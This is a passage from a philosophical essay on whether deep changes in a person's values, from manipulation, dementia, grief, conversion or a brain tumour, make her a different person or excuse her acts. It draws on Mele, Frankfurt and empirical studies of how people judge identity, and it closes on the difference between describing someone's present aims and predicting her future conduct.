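| How deep are the changes? (0 = superficial, 100 = fundamental) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
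| How much has the illness impaired daily life? (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three diseases disrupted daily life about equally (last row), so their overall severity can't explain the other differences. The relatives also rated how much the patient had changed in 15 moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, and in 15 others, such as humour and energy. Moral change was by far the best predictor of how much the patient seemed to have become someone else. Among patients with the same other symptoms, relatives rated loss of identity 0.73 standard deviations higher, on average, for each additional standard deviation of moral change. Trouble with language had a small effect (0.15 standard deviations). Memory loss, depression and changes in the other traits had no measurable effect.

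These people had volunteered through support groups, and each rated both the moral change and the loss of identity. Feeling that she has lost her husband may lead a wife to remember him as more loyal than he was. Still, the result agrees with the experiments about imaginary patients, to whom participants had no personal ties.

This helps the woman less than she might hope. Even in frontotemporal dementia, the relatives' average answer was in the middle of the scale, so they thought the patient was still partly the same person. People also see moral improvement as a change of identity. In the pill experiment, they thought removing psychopathy would change someone even more (74 per cent) than removing empathy.

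We also can't predict what someone will do from the judgment that he has become a different person. A wife may say that her husband has become a stranger because he no longer comforts her when she cries, yet he may never hurt anyone. If he is a head of state, he still commands his army even if she no longer sees him as the same man.

### Gentle Sally

The woman could stop insisting that the killer would be someone else, and say only that the killing wouldn't be her fault. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele that supports her. Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth. Her character rules out even a desire to injure anyone seriously. During the night a team of psychologists erases the values that make her kind and gives her those of a murderer called Chuck. They leave her memory alone,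 so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits her values perfectly, and sees no good reason to resist it if she can get away with it. She kills him that afternoon.

Chuck got his values in a different way from Sally. When he was young he enjoyed torturing animals but had misgivings about it, and he freely set out to get rid of them. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for the murder he commits and that Sally isn't responsible for hers, although the two have much the same values when they kill.

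Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, concludes that a person's history matters. He argues that someone is not responsible for an act if four conditions all hold:

1. For years, her values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recently, manipulators suddenly and radically changed her values, without her consent and through no fault of hers.
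4. Because of her new values, either she can't bring herself to refrain, or the only values that could help her to refrain also come from the manipulation.

Harry Frankfurt took the opposite view. If a person wholeheartedly wants to do what he does, and the desire fits well with the rest of his mind, then "it really does not matter how he got that way" when judging his responsibility (quoted by Mele). On this view, Sally is as guilty as Chuck, provided that her new values fit together. Someone who agrees with Frankfurt might doubt that her values could fit together by morning, since she still remembers years of kindness and presumably has friends who expect more of it.

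Frankfurt's side has a good point about ordinary life, because nobody chooses all the influences that form them. Mele accepts that some hidden influences make no difference to responsibility. In one of his examples, which De Marco and Cyr retell, Carl has given up snacks for six months but sometimes gives in to an urge he could have resisted. A manipulator then starts causing one such urge a day with subliminal messages, and Carl gives in to about 5 per cent of them. It would be odd to say that he is responsible for the snacks he eats after ordinary urges but not for these.

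Sally's excuse also seems to weaken over time. If she went on killing for twenty years and defended her values to anyone who asked, it would be harder to say that those values were Chuck's. Mele's conditions allow for this, because they cover only very recent manipulation. He seems right about the first afternoon, when blaming Sally would mean blaming her for something the psychologists did.

Mele and Frankfurt disagree about whether to blame Sally, but George dies whether or not she is excused. Mele also sets aside the question of identity. In an article about a similar character called Beth, he mentions that readers may worry that another person has replaced her, but says he lacks the space to discuss it.

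### An exception that someone could check beforehand

Suppose the woman now says that nothing could bring her to kill millions unless somebody brainwashed her or something damaged her brain. This is informative only if she can recognise those exceptions by something other than the killing itself. If her only reason for calling a man brainwashed is that he helped to kill thousands of people, her claim means that she would never do it unless she did. No evidence could refute that, and it would be equally true of every policeman at Józefów.

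In a made-up example, a panel of doctors and psychologists receives the full life and health records of 10,000 people, up to the day before each is ordered to kill. The panel marks 200 of them as brainwashed or brain-damaged. The next day 1,000 people obey, including 60 of the 200. The exception covers those 60 killers, and the other 940 count against the claim that ordinary aims prevent killing. If the panel had waited until it knew who had obeyed, it could have applied the exception to all 1,000.

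Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) report experiments in which adults took another person's "true self" to be morally good. Someone who thinks this way will tend to believe that a friend who turns to murder has been taken over by something, and that a friend who turns to charity is showing her real self. The young Russian does something similar in the later version of his story quoted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016). He asks his wife to regard the man who wants the land back as his "corrupted later self", though in middle age he would probably say that he had grown up.

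Mele's conditions avoid this mistake because they concern how a person's values changed, not whether the new values are bad. They would apply equally to a cruel man whom psychologists made kind overnight, and he would get no credit for helping his neighbour the next morning. Other philosophers, whom De Marco and Cyr call bypassing theorists, ask more generally whether a change bypassed a person's ability to examine her values and decide whether to keep them. Their test can cover injuries too. In an example from De Marco and Cyr, a strange electromagnetic storm over Natalie's house changes her in the same way that Sally was changed. Nobody manipulated Natalie, but the storm bypassed her judgment just as completely. Thought reform is a harder case, because the captors both wore prisoners down and appealed to their ideals.

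### From growing old to a tumour

Suppose that in six different lives the woman comes to want everyone in a neighbouring country dead.

In the first life she grows old. In the last experiment of their 2014 paper, Strohminger and Nichols asked 79 people to imagine meeting a friend after forty years. On average, they thought becoming cruel would alter his true self by 71 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for fading childhood memories. So the woman's friends might well say that she was no longer herself. But nobody brainwashed her, and her brain is healthy for her age. If she counts ageing as an exception, her claim will stop applying to her even though nothing unusual has happened.

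In the second, the neighbours' bombs kill her son. Grief can keep people from sleeping or thinking clearly, which looks a little like damage. But her hatred is also a response to what the neighbouring country did, so it has a reason, though not one that could justify what she wants. If another mother with the same grief had founded a hospital, hardly anyone would call her brain-damaged. Grief doesn't fit neatly with the idea of a lost self, either. Parfit quotes a passage from Proust in which a person's self dies when he stops grieving for those he loved.

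In the third case, she reads the books of a new movement, goes to its meetings and argues with friends who disagree. After two years she accepts its teaching that the neighbours must die. She has used her own judgment throughout, though perhaps badly. If she calls this brainwashing, her only reason can be the conclusion she reached.

Medication is easier to identify because a doctor can look up when the woman started taking a drug without knowing what she has done since. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease have made patients gamble compulsively, so a prescription can change what a person wants. But a chemical cause isn't enough to make the change an exception. People take drugs to reduce their appetite, and a patient recovering from depression may say that her tablets have made her herself again. To avoid judging a drug by its results, the woman could ask whether she knew about the effect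 and agreed to it beforehand.

In the fifth life she joins a sect of her own free will. A year later she sleeps four hours a night and sees nobody from outside. An observer could record all this before she harmed anyone, but the same record might describe a nun in a strict convent, and the woman would then have to count the nun as an exception too. The philosopher Gideon Yaffe, whose view De Marco and Cyr discuss, suggests another sign. He compares a man whose captor has kept him in a dark room since childhood to make him docile with a man confined in the same way through bad luck. If the first man began to turn out differently, his captor would correct him, so fewer lives are open to him. An observer could check whether the sect's leader corrects every doubt in this way. De Marco and Cyr object that a manipulator might die right after implanting the new values, yet his victim would seem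 no freer.

In the sixth life she has a tumour. A scan can reveal it whatever she has done, and the Virginia teacher's urges disappeared and returned with his tumour. This exception passes the test most easily, but it is hard to use in advance, because most people with brain tumours never attack anyone and a clear scan can't rule out a tumour a year later.

The woman could limit her exceptions to causes that others can check, such as tumours, drugs and locked doors. Her claim would then be informative, but the exceptions would not cover the old woman, the bereaved mother and the convert, who want the neighbours dead just as much, or nearly all the policemen at Józefów. If she widens the exceptions to cover all six lives, almost any change in her values will count as one, and again nobody will be able to predict anything from her claim.

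### Describing and predicting

None of this matters much if the woman only means to describe herself as she is now. An engineer who tests a bridge in May and finds it can hold ten tonnes isn't wrong if rust has weakened it by November. Similarly, if the woman's aims rule out killing millions today, a tumour that changes her next year doesn't make that false. Sally could have said the same about herself as she got into bed.

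Anyone relying on a person's claim that her aims rule out mass killing needs to know what she will do in the future, when those aims may have changed. Suppose a woman would never take part in a mass killing while she kept her present aims, but has a 2 per cent chance of losing them over the next thirty years, and would have a 10 per cent chance of taking part if she lost them. Her overall chance of taking part is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or one in 500. If a million people were exactly like her, all of them could truthfully say today that their aims ruled it out, but about 2,000 of them would take part.

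These numbers are invented, and the second probability would be far smaller in a peaceful country, where hardly anyone gets the opportunity. But whatever the right numbers are, the woman doesn't lower them by adding "unless I lose my aims".

A friend who wants to know what she is like needs the claim only as a description, but someone deciding whether to give her sole control of a weapon needs it as a prediction, and has to allow for years in which she may be ill, bereaved or under someone else's control. She can't remove that risk by examining her values, however sincerely she holds them. But like the young Russian, she could make arrangements while she still holds them, such as insisting that nobody fire the weapon on her order alone.
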